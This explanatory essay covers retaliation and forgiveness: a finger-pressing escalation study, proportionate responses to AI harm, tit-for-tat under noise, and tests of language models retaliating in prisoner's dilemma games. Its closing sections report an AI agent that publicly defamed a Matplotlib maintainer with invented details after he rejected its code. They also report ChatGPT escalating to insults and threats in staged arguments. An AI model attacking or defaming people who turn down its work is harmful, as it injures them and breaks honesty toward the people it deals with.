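Six pairs of people took part. Each person rested their left index finger in a support beneath a small lever with a force sensor. A motor first pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's fingers for three seconds at a time. The experimenters told each person to use the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

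The force rose in every pair, and this didn't require anyone to be angry or dishonest. On average it grew by 38% at each turn, and after eight turns it had increased by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times the starting force.

A second experiment tested the cause. Twelve people felt a motor press on the left index finger and then tried to reproduce the force. They consistently pressed too hard when they pushed on that finger directly with the right hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the effects of its own movements and dampens the resulting sensation, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. Two children who each insist that the other hit harder may both be reporting what they felt.

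The 38% comes from a small study of touch and can't be assumed to hold for other conflicts. A hospital suing a vendor doesn't judge the force of its lawsuit by touch, and an AI system need not share this quirk of human perception. The experiment does show that a rule of equal return can fail as a limit when each side measures its own blows. Even an AI system that recorded exactly what it had done to someone could misjudge how much that person had suffered. An outside judge may help because she feels neither side's blows.

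### What is hard about harm from AI

H is harder to determine for software because one fault can cause damage in many places. A careless clerk might delete one hospital's records, but a vendor that skips a test and then sells its agent to 1,000 hospitals may cause the same loss in many of them. A court would have to decide whether the vendor had committed one enormous wrong or many wrongs with an H of 100 each.

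Adding up the harms seems fair if the vendor knew how widely it would sell the agent, because it then chose to expose all those hospitals to the risk. It seems much less fair when each harm is trivial. If a faulty agent wastes one minute for each of a million people, the total is nearly two years, but few people would want to punish its developer as though it had locked someone up for that long.

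The usual debate about repeat offenders offers limited help here. Many retributivists refuse to punish a thief more severely for a second theft, because he has already been punished for the first. Others say that a repeat offender has also failed to organize his life to avoid reoffending. Von Hirsch favors slightly lighter sentences for first offenders, partly out of sympathy for human frailty. A hundred copies of an agent that make the same mistake on the same morning do not fit any of these descriptions. But if the vendor learns of the first deletion and then leaves the fault in place, its degree of responsibility (r) for later deletions rises.

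Several people may share responsibility for a single deletion. If H is 100, and the manager who approved the release has an r of 0.2, the engineer who skipped the test has an r of 0.05, and the employee has an r of 0, they deserve punishments of 20, 5 and 0. These figures don't have to add up to 100, just as two saboteurs who planned the deletion together could each deserve 100. Adding the other 75 to the manager's punishment would punish him for more than he did, even though the patients may feel that most of the punishment is missing.

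There is no agreed way to measure r for the agent itself. Criminal law grades human fault by whether a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, and it is unclear how, or whether, these categories apply to a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the requirement that whoever is punished can understand the punishment as condemnation and not merely as rough treatment. Philosophers already argue about whether states and corporations can deserve punishment.

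Even if an AI system could be culpable, someone would still have to judge how severe its punishment was. Von Hirsch proposes comparing penalties by how much they typically reduce a person's quality of life. Software has no typical quality of life, so it is hard to say whether retraining an agent would be harsher than taking away its access to files, or whether either would be a hardship for it.

### Proportion to desert and proportion to a purpose

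People who call a response to AI harm "disproportionate" may mean that it is more than the wrongdoer deserves, or that it is more than its purpose requires. The second meaning is closer to how human rights lawyers use the word. Von Hirsch treats proportion to desert as backward-looking, because it compares a punishment with a past wrong, while proportion to a purpose is forward-looking, because it compares the burdens of a measure with what it will achieve.

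Frase's *Limiting Excessive Prison Sentences Under Federal and State Constitutions* sets out two tests for whether a measure is proportionate to its purpose. A measure fails the first if its burdens outweigh its benefits, and the second if a milder measure would achieve the same result.

Suppose the hospital withdraws the agent's permission to delete files. An agent with an r of 0 deserves no punishment, but the restriction is still proportionate as a safety measure because it prevents further losses and does little harm. Shutting the agent down might fail the first test if the agent also reminded thousands of patients about urgent appointments. It would fail the second test if having an employee confirm each deletion would protect the records just as well.

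This kind of proportion works better for faults that repeat. Frase explains that a utilitarian, who judges a penalty by its consequences, considers the total harm from all acts of the same kind and how hard they are to detect. A fault that wastes a minute of each user's time might therefore justify an expensive repair, even though each user has little to complain about and the developer deserves little punishment.

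Proportionality also takes account of the damage that severe penalties can do. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that matching penalties to the seriousness of crimes gives an offender "a motive to stop at the lesser" crime. Frase gives the example of harsh penalties that encourage offenders to kill witnesses. An AI vendor facing ruin over any reported failure might likewise be tempted to destroy the logs needed to find the fault.

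But keeping a response proportionate to its purpose does not by itself protect the innocent. Ruining the hospital employee, whose r is 0, could pass both of Frase's tests if it made enough other people careful. A utilitarian could reply that people would soon lose respect for a system that ruined the innocent. That is probably true, but the employee's protection would then depend on what the public finds out.

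Some legal scholars would combine the two. In *Proportionalities*, Lee (2024) describes Marah Stith McLeod's proposal that a judge first decide the most an offender deserves. The judge would then choose the penalty, at or below that maximum, that best serves the full range of sentencing aims, such as deterrence and rehabilitation. The vendor with an r of 0.3 could receive a penalty of up to 30. If a penalty of 10 were enough to make it test its next agent properly, the judge could impose 10.

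The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to using desert only as an upper limit on punishment. To say that someone deserves a punishment is to say that there is some reason to give it to him, so it is odd to use desert as a limit while denying that it ever counts in favor of punishing. McLeod's proposal seems to avoid this objection, since retribution is usually one of the aims her judge weighs.

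A limit based on what an agent deserves applies only to punishment. A hospital may restrict a blameless agent, as it may lock away a faulty machine, without claiming that the agent deserves it. But the limit on the restriction then depends entirely on how dangerous the agent is, so a hospital that overestimates the danger could keep a useful and harmless agent switched off for years.

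## What does tit-for-tat do after a mistake or a misunderstanding?

After a single mistake, two tit-for-tat players can keep punishing each other indefinitely. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, the players eventually cooperate only half the time. Forgiving about one defection in three prevents most of this damage, so the problem is strict tit-for-tat more than retaliation in general.

### Why tit-for-tat does well without mistakes

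Suppose the hospital and the vendor agree to exchange full incident reports every month. Each would like to read the other's report while holding back its own, which might be embarrassing or help someone sue. Sending the report counts as cooperating and holding it back as defecting. With the usual payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, each month looks like this:

| | Vendor sends its report | Vendor holds it back |
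|---|---|---|
| Hospital sends its report | 3 points each | Hospital 0, vendor 5 |
| Hospital holds it back | Hospital 5, vendor 0 | 1 point each |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, each side does better in a single month by holding back, but if both hold back, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in two computer tournaments around 1980. In the first, each of 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points a match, where unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again.

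Tit-for-tat won on total points because it got so many opponents to cooperate, even though it can never outscore the other player in a match. It was nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear, and Axelrod thought its clarity helped draw other players into long-term cooperation.

The retaliation matters because it makes defecting score worse than cooperating. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates again gets 5 points and then 0, while two rounds of cooperation would have earned 6. A player who defects ten times in a row gets 14 points, compared with 30 for cooperating every time. Against someone who always cooperates, the same ten defections would earn 50.

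*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. In its model, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. Let r be how much more likely the other player is to cooperate after you cooperate than after you defect. Cooperating then loses you c and gains you b × r on average, so it leaves you better off only if r is greater than c/b. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1. A player who always cooperates has an r of 0, which gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate.

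This is a strong case for some retaliation in a long relationship, and it doesn't depend on anyone deserving punishment. Tit-for-tat is also a fairly mild deterrent, because a player who defects once and then immediately resumes cooperating faces only one round of retaliation.

The tournaments give less support to tit-for-tat as the best strategy. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, revived the original programs and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so tit-for-tat was the most likely winner of the original tournament, but Borufsen's program could have won instead.

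Rapoport and his co-authors took the scores from the first tournament and divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, with the three group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these contests, while the program that originally came second won 30%. The eight programs that never defected first together took 99.7% of the wins. The evidence for not defecting first is therefore much stronger than the evidence for copying the other side's every move.

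### Ten rounds after one accident

Axelrod's programs never made a move by mistake or misread an opponent's move. Game theorists call the chance of such errors "noise".

Suppose the hospital and the vendor both use tit-for-tat, and in the third month the vendor's mail server fails, so its report never goes out. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Round | Vendor | Hospital | Vendor's points | Hospital's points |
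|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | D (accident) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | | 26 | 26 |

The hospital withholds its report in round 4 because the vendor's was missing in round 3. The vendor sent its report in round 4 and got nothing in return, so it withholds its own in round 5. Neither strategy has a way to end the retaliation, and each side ends up with 26 points instead of 30.

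Another accident could end the alternating defections. If the vendor sent its report by mistake in round 5, both sides would have cooperated in that round and would keep cooperating. If the hospital's report went missing instead, both would have defected and would keep defecting, for 1 point a round each, until another accident.

This pattern also depends on both players moving at once. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, points out that when two tit-for-tat players take turns, one accidental defection leads to unbroken mutual punishment. Each player copies the other's last defection, so neither sees another cooperative move. People in a dispute often take turns responding to each other, so the table may make tit-for-tat look better than it would be in practice.

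### The long-run cost

When two players use the same strategy, their long-run losses depend on p, the chance that a player cooperates after the other has cooperated, and q, the chance that he cooperates after the other has defected. Let x be the long-run share of rounds in which each player cooperates.

In any round, the other player cooperated last time with probability x and defected with probability 1 − x. The chance of cooperating now is therefore p × x + q × (1 − x). In the long run this must equal x itself, so:

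x = px + q(1 − x)

x(1 − p + q) = q

x = q / (1 − p + q)

Strict tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, so the formula gives 0/0, because without mistakes the long-run result depends on how the game began. If each player makes the opposite of the intended move with a small probability e, then p = 1 − e and q = e, and the formula gives e / (e + e), which is one half. The error rate cancels out, so one error in every thousand moves leads to the same long-run result as one in every ten.

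When both players cooperate half the time, the four possible outcomes are equally common. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a round, down from 3. Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would average the same. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits this result to Per Molander. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, describes the decline as drastic "at arbitrarily low noise levels".

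But the decline can be slow. If the players start by cooperating, the gap between their cooperation rate and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e each round, where e is the error rate. Cooperation falls to 75% after about 34 rounds with a 1% error rate, and after about 350 rounds with a 0.1% error rate. Two organizations that rarely make mistakes and deal with each other only twenty times would lose very little by using tit-for-tat.

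### How much to forgive

A player using generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but forgives a defection with probability q. The higher q is, the sooner a feud ends. If q is too high, though, the other player can profit by defecting now and then.

To find the limit, suppose the vendor defects once against a generous hospital and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 points in the round when it defects, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round the hospital forgives it with probability q, and the vendor gets its usual 3 points. Otherwise the hospital retaliates and the vendor gets 0. The expected loss is therefore 3(1 − q). Defecting does not pay as long as:

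3(1 − q) ≥ 2

q ≤ 1/3

A vendor that defected in every round would get 5 points when the hospital forgave it and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. If q is below one half, this is less than the 3 points per round from mutual cooperation, so the limit of one third already makes constant defection worse than cooperating. At exactly one third, an occasional defection breaks even, so a cautious player might forgive slightly less often.

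With a 1% error rate, p is 0.99 and q stays close to one third. The formula gives 0.333 / (0.01 + 0.333), so the two players cooperate about 97% of the time and earn about 2.97 points a round. Counting retaliations gives the same result. The other player retaliates against an accidental defection with probability two thirds, the first player retaliates against that with probability two thirds, and so on. Each accident therefore adds two retaliations on average, making three defections, so a 1% error rate leads to defections in about 3% of moves.

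Only one player has to be generous for both to benefit. If the hospital forgives a third of defections and the vendor uses ordinary tit-for-tat, Grim's payoff formula gives the hospital about 2.92 points a round and the vendor 2.97. Each would get 2.25 if neither forgave.

Forgiveness is a disadvantage against a player who always defects. Ordinary tit-for-tat soon defects every time too and gets 1 point a round. The generous player still cooperates a third of the time and gets nothing in those rounds, so it averages only 0.67 points, while the defector's average rises from 1 to 2.33. The defector would still have earned more by cooperating, but that doesn't help a hospital whose vendor is too stubborn or short-sighted to see it.

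Whether generosity is worthwhile depends on which opponents a player expects to meet. With a 1% error rate, a generous player scores about 0.67 points more per round than a tit-for-tat player would against tit-for-tat opponents, and about 0.33 points less against constant defectors. If everyone else belongs to one of these groups, generosity gives a higher average score when more than about a third of them use tit-for-tat.

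A player who wants to deter defection can also forgive less of it in a shorter relationship, because retaliation requires another round. If the chance of another round is w, the expected loss from a defection falls to 3w(1 − q). When w is 0.9, a player can forgive at most about 26% of defections before defecting becomes profitable. When w is below two thirds, defecting is profitable even against a player who never forgives.

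Simulations of evolving populations suggest that strict retaliation may have to come before generosity. Grim repeated a simulation by the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund with 121 strategies, in which successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. Strategies that always defected did best at first by exploiting those that cooperated too readily. By the 250th generation, an imperfect tit-for-tat that made 1% errors had nearly eliminated the defectors. Versions that forgave 10%, then 20%, then 30% of defections replaced it in turn, after which the population stopped evolving.

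The best rate of forgiveness depends on the setting. When Grim placed the players on a grid, where each dealt only with its neighbors and copied the most successful of them, the best strategy seemed to be forgiving two thirds of defections rather than a third.

Wolfe and Plotkin studied players who learn by repeatedly adjusting their own p and q in whichever direction raises their own payoff fastest. In a population of 2,500 players that all learned at the same speed, everyone ended up always defecting. When some learned faster than others, the population went through a period in which hardly anyone forgave, then settled on generous tit-for-tat, because the slow learners kept rewarding cooperation long enough for it to recover.

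### Accepting punishment for one's own mistake

A player who knows that it made a mistake can also accept the retaliation without answering it. This is the idea behind contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, credit to the economist Robert Sugden. The strategy keeps track of whether each player is in good or bad standing:

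- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
- A player who defects while provoked stays in good standing. Being provoked means being in good standing when the other player is not.
- A player who defects in any other situation falls into bad standing.

A contrite player starts by cooperating and defects only when provoked. If the vendor's server fails in round 3, the vendor falls into bad standing. In round 4 the hospital holds back its report, which it may do without losing its good standing. The vendor sends its own report in that round, which restores its good standing. Both cooperate from round 5 onward. Over ten rounds each gets 29 points, compared with 26 under ordinary tit-for-tat. Against a constant defector, a contrite player loses no more points than an ordinary tit-for-tat player, since a player in good standing can keep retaliating.

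It works because both sides agree about what happened in round 3. Suppose the vendor sent its report, but the hospital's spam filter hid it. The hospital believes the vendor has defected, so it considers itself provoked and holds back in round 4. The vendor knows it sent the report, so it sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in round 5. By then the hospital thinks the matter is settled, and it takes the retaliation as a new offence. The feud continues as it would under ordinary tit-for-tat, except that each side now has a record showing that the other is to blame.

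Generous tit-for-tat can recover from both mistakes and misunderstandings because it sometimes forgives a defection, regardless of who was at fault. If two players using it misread 1% of moves and make no other mistakes, they still cooperate about 98% of the time.

Another strategy, Pavlov, cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After one accidental defection, two Pavlov players both defect once and then both cooperate again. But against a constant defector, Pavlov cooperates every other round and averages only half a point per round. Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a variant, Prudent Pavlov, that can recover from both slips and misreadings, so a strategy that remembers standing need not share contrite tit-for-tat's weakness.

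### Tournaments with noise

In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament with noise and found that tit-for-tat "performed rather poorly". Strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis to study what happens when players carry out moves wrongly. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without any risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. The study did not cover cases where players misread each other's moves, so its results for contrition probably do not carry over to disputes about what happened.

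Knight and colleagues found some evidence against generosity when they reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would be reversed. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated only 61% of the time, less than the average player and less than tit-for-tat (70%).

Knight and colleagues point out that most of the programs in that tournament came from people who had no reason to expect noise, and that many would have added ways to recover from errors if they had known. Among opponents that handle mistakes badly, a program may do better by being a little less cooperative than the others, so the best amount of forgiveness seems to depend a great deal on the other players. The same study advises being generous in noisy settings while also adjusting to how cooperative the other players are.

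A more patient approach is to find out whether a defection was an accident before answering it. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that learns how the other player usually behaves. When a move doesn't fit, the program plays for a few rounds as if nothing has changed and tracks the other player's next moves. If the odd behavior stops, the program treats it as noise. If it continues, the program treats it as a change of strategy and responds to the new strategy.

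Au and Nau entered versions of this program in a 2005 competition with 165 entries, in which one move in ten was reversed. The best version finished third, behind two programs whose teammates sacrificed points to help them. Waiting loses a few points when the other player really has turned hostile, but Au and Nau found that mutual defection was harder to escape than to avoid.

The idea comes from a British officer's story about the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets when a salvo of shells sent both sides into cover. A German then climbed back up, called out that he hoped no one was hurt, and said, "It is not our fault. It is that damned Prussian artillery." The British could believe him because the German infantry had been keeping the peace. An apology like this can prevent retaliation after a single incident, while a program that can only cooperate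 or defect gets the same evidence only after several rounds. The story also suggests that a record of good behavior is worth having before anything goes wrong, since the same words from a hostile unit might not have persuaded anyone.

### Where the model stops applying

The repeated game adds up points over many rounds, so a bad round can always be offset by better ones. This doesn't hold if the harm is irreversible. A hospital can make up for a month without an incident report, but if a patient died because the report was missing, no later cooperation between the two sides can make up for the death. If a defection could destroy the other side, there might be no later round in which to retaliate, so protection would have to come before the first defection.

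In a student research project, *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, Gevers simulated a world in which players that run out of energy die. Harsher conditions favored more generous strategies, while contrite ones did best when mistakes or potential defectors were more common. These results show which strategies spread through a population. A strategy can spread even while many of the players using it die, so the results don't show that generosity is safe for an individual player.

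Tit-for-tat has little to offer in a one-off encounter, because the threat to retaliate next time is empty if the parties won't meet again. People sometimes retaliate against strangers they will never meet again, and this may deter others who hear of it. But this deterrence works differently, because it depends on third parties learning what happened and recognizing the person who retaliated. If the story spreads without mentioning that the first injury was an accident, that person could look like the aggressor.

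The payoffs also depend on each side being able to hurt the other enough to matter. The vendor gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 when the hospital retaliates, so defecting leaves it worse off. If the vendor had 1,000 other customers and lost only 1 point to the hospital's retaliation, it would come out a point ahead each time it defected and then resumed cooperating. The hospital could then follow tit-for-tat perfectly without deterring the vendor. A person facing a far more powerful AI system could be in the hospital's position, and so could an AI system that its developer can switch off at any time.

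Real retaliation can also vary in size, but the players in this game can only cooperate or defect, so tit-for-tat can't escalate. People in the finger-pressing experiment did escalate, even though they were trying to return exactly the force they had felt.

The model also doesn't let anyone repair the cause of a mistake. Retaliation can change the behavior of someone who chose to defect, but it can't fix a broken mail server. If the hospital and the vendor were both generous and each reduced its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, each would defect in about 0.3% of rounds instead of 3%. With the same reduction, two strict tit-for-tat players would start feuding later, but in the long run they would still cooperate only half the time.

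Finally, tit-for-tat requires each player to know who did what. If three vendors' agents can all edit the hospital's records and some records disappear, tit-for-tat gives the hospital no way to decide which vendor to retaliate against. If only one agent was responsible, retaliating against all three vendors would punish two that had done nothing, and those two might retaliate in turn.

Even two parties may remember the past differently. *Don't Look Back in Anger* points out that formal theories of cooperation usually assume both sides know the history of the game. In many conflicts, each side believes it is innocent and is owed an apology, and sees compromise as giving in to a bully. Contrition is then impossible, because neither side thinks it has done anything wrong. Generosity could still end the feud, but only if one side forgave what it sincerely believed was an unprovoked attack.

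## Do AI systems retaliate, and do they forgive?

Many language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, retaliate when another player betrays them in a repeated game. How often they forgive depends on the model, its version and the opponent. At least one AI agent has publicly attacked a person who rejected its work, though its instructions were probably a large part of the reason. This behavior doesn't show that AI systems hold grudges, because a system that copies people or plays to win can behave the same way.

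### Betrayal in repeated games

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. In six of them, models from Google and OpenAI competed against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and random play. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and lasted at most 30 rounds. Each model received this probability and the history of its current match.

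The seventh tournament added a model from Anthropic and dropped most of the standard strategies. This is how often each model cooperated in it, depending on what had happened in the round before:

| Model | Both had cooperated | The other player had betrayed it | It had betrayed the other player | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic, 2024) | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
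| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI, 2024) | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, 2025) | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

Claude forgave most betrayals, while Gemini forgave about one in eleven. These rates are probably based on few cases, because all three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

Forgiving as much as Claude did is risky. In this tournament, a match had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. By the calculation used earlier for generous tit-for-tat, a player who betrayed Claude once and then cooperated would gain 2 points and lose only about 1 in the next round, on average. Against Gemini, the expected loss would be about 2.5 points, so the betrayal would leave the player worse off. The tournament results only partly fit this. Successful players gained copies as the tournament went on, and Gemini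 grew from four copies to six while Claude grew from four to five. GPT-4o mini shrank from four to three, although it forgave less than Claude.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini were also about three times as forgiving when they played mostly against other language models as when they played among the standard strategies. Among the standard strategies, with the same 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of betrayals and Gemini 3.4%.

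These tournaments had no accidental moves, but Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding a random player to one of them. In that tournament, GPT-4o mini forgave 23.4% of betrayals and Gemini forgave 11%. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini learned to forgive random defections. But each model saw only its current match, so it could not learn that the tournament as a whole was noisy, and a different mix of opponents may explain the change in Gemini's behavior. Forgiving a random player also gains nothing, because that player cooperates half the time regardless of what its opponent does.

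A larger comparison includes newer models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most of the games, including the prisoner's dilemma, lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. All of them played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and constant defection, and 16 mostly cheaper models also played one another. These are some of the results from the games about cooperation:

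| Model | Cooperated after the other side cooperated | Cooperated after the other side defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano (2025) | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The gap between the two columns measures how much a model's cooperation depends on whether the other side cooperated. It is large for the first three models, which clearly retaliated. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever the other side did, so its defections were not really retaliation. Llama cooperated slightly more after a defection, which gives its partner a reason to defect.

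Most of the Claude models forgave 4% to 9% of defections, which Affonso says keeps them from getting locked permanently into mutual defection after a single offence. That may be true in a very long game, but these games lasted ten rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 forgave only about one defection in 22. One of the paper's sample responses shows Opus 4.6 cooperating after a betrayal, which was rare according to the paper's own figures.

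Affonso's figures and the 62.6% for Claude 3 Haiku measure forgiveness in different situations, so they don't show that Claude became much less forgiving between 2024 and 2026. Some of Affonso's opponents always defected, and forgiving them repeatedly would be foolish. His figures also count rounds in which both sides had defected, while the Haiku figure covers only betrayals of a player who had cooperated.

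In Affonso's data, though, models from the same company changed a great deal between versions. Payne and Alloui-Cros had described Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI's models as trusting. Affonso found that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini, 2024) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano, 2025), while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025) to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash, 2025). A hospital that tests how its AI agent handles a dispute would need to repeat the test after every upgrade.

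### Mistakes and misreadings

Most of Affonso's fixed opponents followed exact rules, so they never defected by mistake. Real partners sometimes do, and language models are themselves fairly erratic. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares models' moves in ten-round games with the standard strategy each model most resembled. Depending on the model, play departed from that strategy in about 7% to 21% of rounds, including 20.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and 21.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano (2026).

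Some of these departures may have been good moves that no standard strategy would make. But if they were all accidents, and two such models otherwise played tit-for-tat, their cooperation would fall to 75% after about four rounds at the lower rate and just over one round at the higher rate. With a 1% error rate, the same decline took 34 rounds.

Models can also misjudge whom they are playing against. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds each, 50 against each of five opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, one moved at random and one played tit-for-tat. The fifth, known as grim trigger, cooperated until the model first defected and then defected forever. None of the opponents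 made accidental moves. The model did not know how long the game would last and could see only the latest ten rounds.

The researchers divided the model's reasoning into sentences and checked after each one which opponent the model had identified. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, its final answer was wrong. In 94.6% of the rounds it got wrong, it had identified tit-for-tat correctly earlier in its reasoning. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, so it kept defecting. It also expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not its answer was right.

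Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model must have started each of these feuds. Ten rounds later, its first defection had dropped out of the history it could see. If both sides had defected in all ten rounds, the model could not tell from that history whether the opponent was retaliating or simply hostile. Das and Dube acknowledge that different opponents can look identical in this situation, so some of the errors were not failures of reasoning.

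A player in this position could find out whether its opponent is a constant defector or is playing tit-for-tat by cooperating for two rounds. It would lose 2 points against a constant defector, but against tit-for-tat it would restore cooperation and gain 2 extra points in every later round. The model usually doesn't try this, apparently because it has become too confident in its answer.

Researchers could tell a model that a particular defection was an accident, then see whether it retaliated anyway. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) comes close to this. Its games included accidental moves, and in some of them players could exchange messages that gave information about what they would do next. A model playing under one persona returned to cooperation after 9% of mutual defections without messages and 22% with them. Messages made no such difference to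 a persona that defected almost all the time.

Generous tit-for-tat can forgive up to a third of defections without knowing their cause, so the paper goes too far in maintaining that a cooperative player can safely forgive only if it can tell an honest mistake from exploitation. But a player who could reliably recognize accidents could forgive all of them and still punish every deliberate betrayal. Friendly messages help with this only as long as they usually turn out to be true, since a dishonest player could send them too.

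### Answering insults with insults

Models also return hostility in conversation. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes a study in which Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper used five real, filmed arguments over parking spaces. They gave ChatGPT 4.0, a version from 2023, the background to each argument and asked it to respond as the dispute went on. It was often sarcastic, and as the arguments progressed it produced insults, swear words and threats. In several cases it was ruder than the people had been.

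The university's claim that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge" goes well beyond this evidence. The researchers asked ChatGPT to take part in someone else's quarrel, so it was not responding to harm done to itself. A screenwriter given the same task might have written the same threats. The study supports Tantucci and Culpeper's narrower finding that a hostile conversation can override a model's usual politeness. That would be a practical problem for a hospital whose chatbot has to answer angry patients.

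### An agent's attack on a programmer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work online by itself.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) writes that turning the change down was routine, because Matplotlib required a human who understood any new code to take part in submitting it. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh added that he had set this task aside to help new programmers learn. He had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken.

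The agent then published a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and said he had rejected the code because AI threatened him and he wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". It had searched his past work and looked up personal information, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. It linked to the post in the Matplotlib discussion and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting Matplotlib." In a second blog post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned.

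The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) reports that Tim Hoffmann, another Matplotlib developer, replied by urging the agent to behave and to try to understand the project's AI policy. Shambaugh told it that people and AI agents were still developing norms for dealing with each other, and wrote, "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same." He also told it that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was an inappropriate response to a rejected change. The agent published an apology the day after the rejection, and began it by saying that it had "crossed a line".

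These replies may have helped. They explained the rule, named the offence and left the agent a way to back down, and neither man attacked it in return. But the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously in mid-February, said he had told it "You should act more professional" after it reported negative feedback. It is unclear which of these messages led to the apology or, as The Register points out, whether the agent or a person wrote it.

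An apology from a language model could be as imitative as the attack was, so the model's later behavior is better evidence. *From Apology to Action* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to study whether models that apologize go on to cooperate. After apologizing, MJ Rathbun kept submitting code to other projects. It also said its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers.

The agent correctly understood that Shambaugh had rejected its code because an AI had submitted it, but it attributed the decision to his insecurity when he was following a rule. It also assumed that the code was worth having, but the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use.

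Other people then misread the dispute. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. The technology site Ars Technica published an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later admitted this. Readers who relied only on the agent's post or those quotations could not judge well who had wronged whom.

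### The agent and its instructions

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" and said he gave the agent very little day-to-day guidance. He said he hadn't asked for the attack or read it before the agent published it. He also switched between models from several companies, so the attack can't easily be blamed on one of them. He left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

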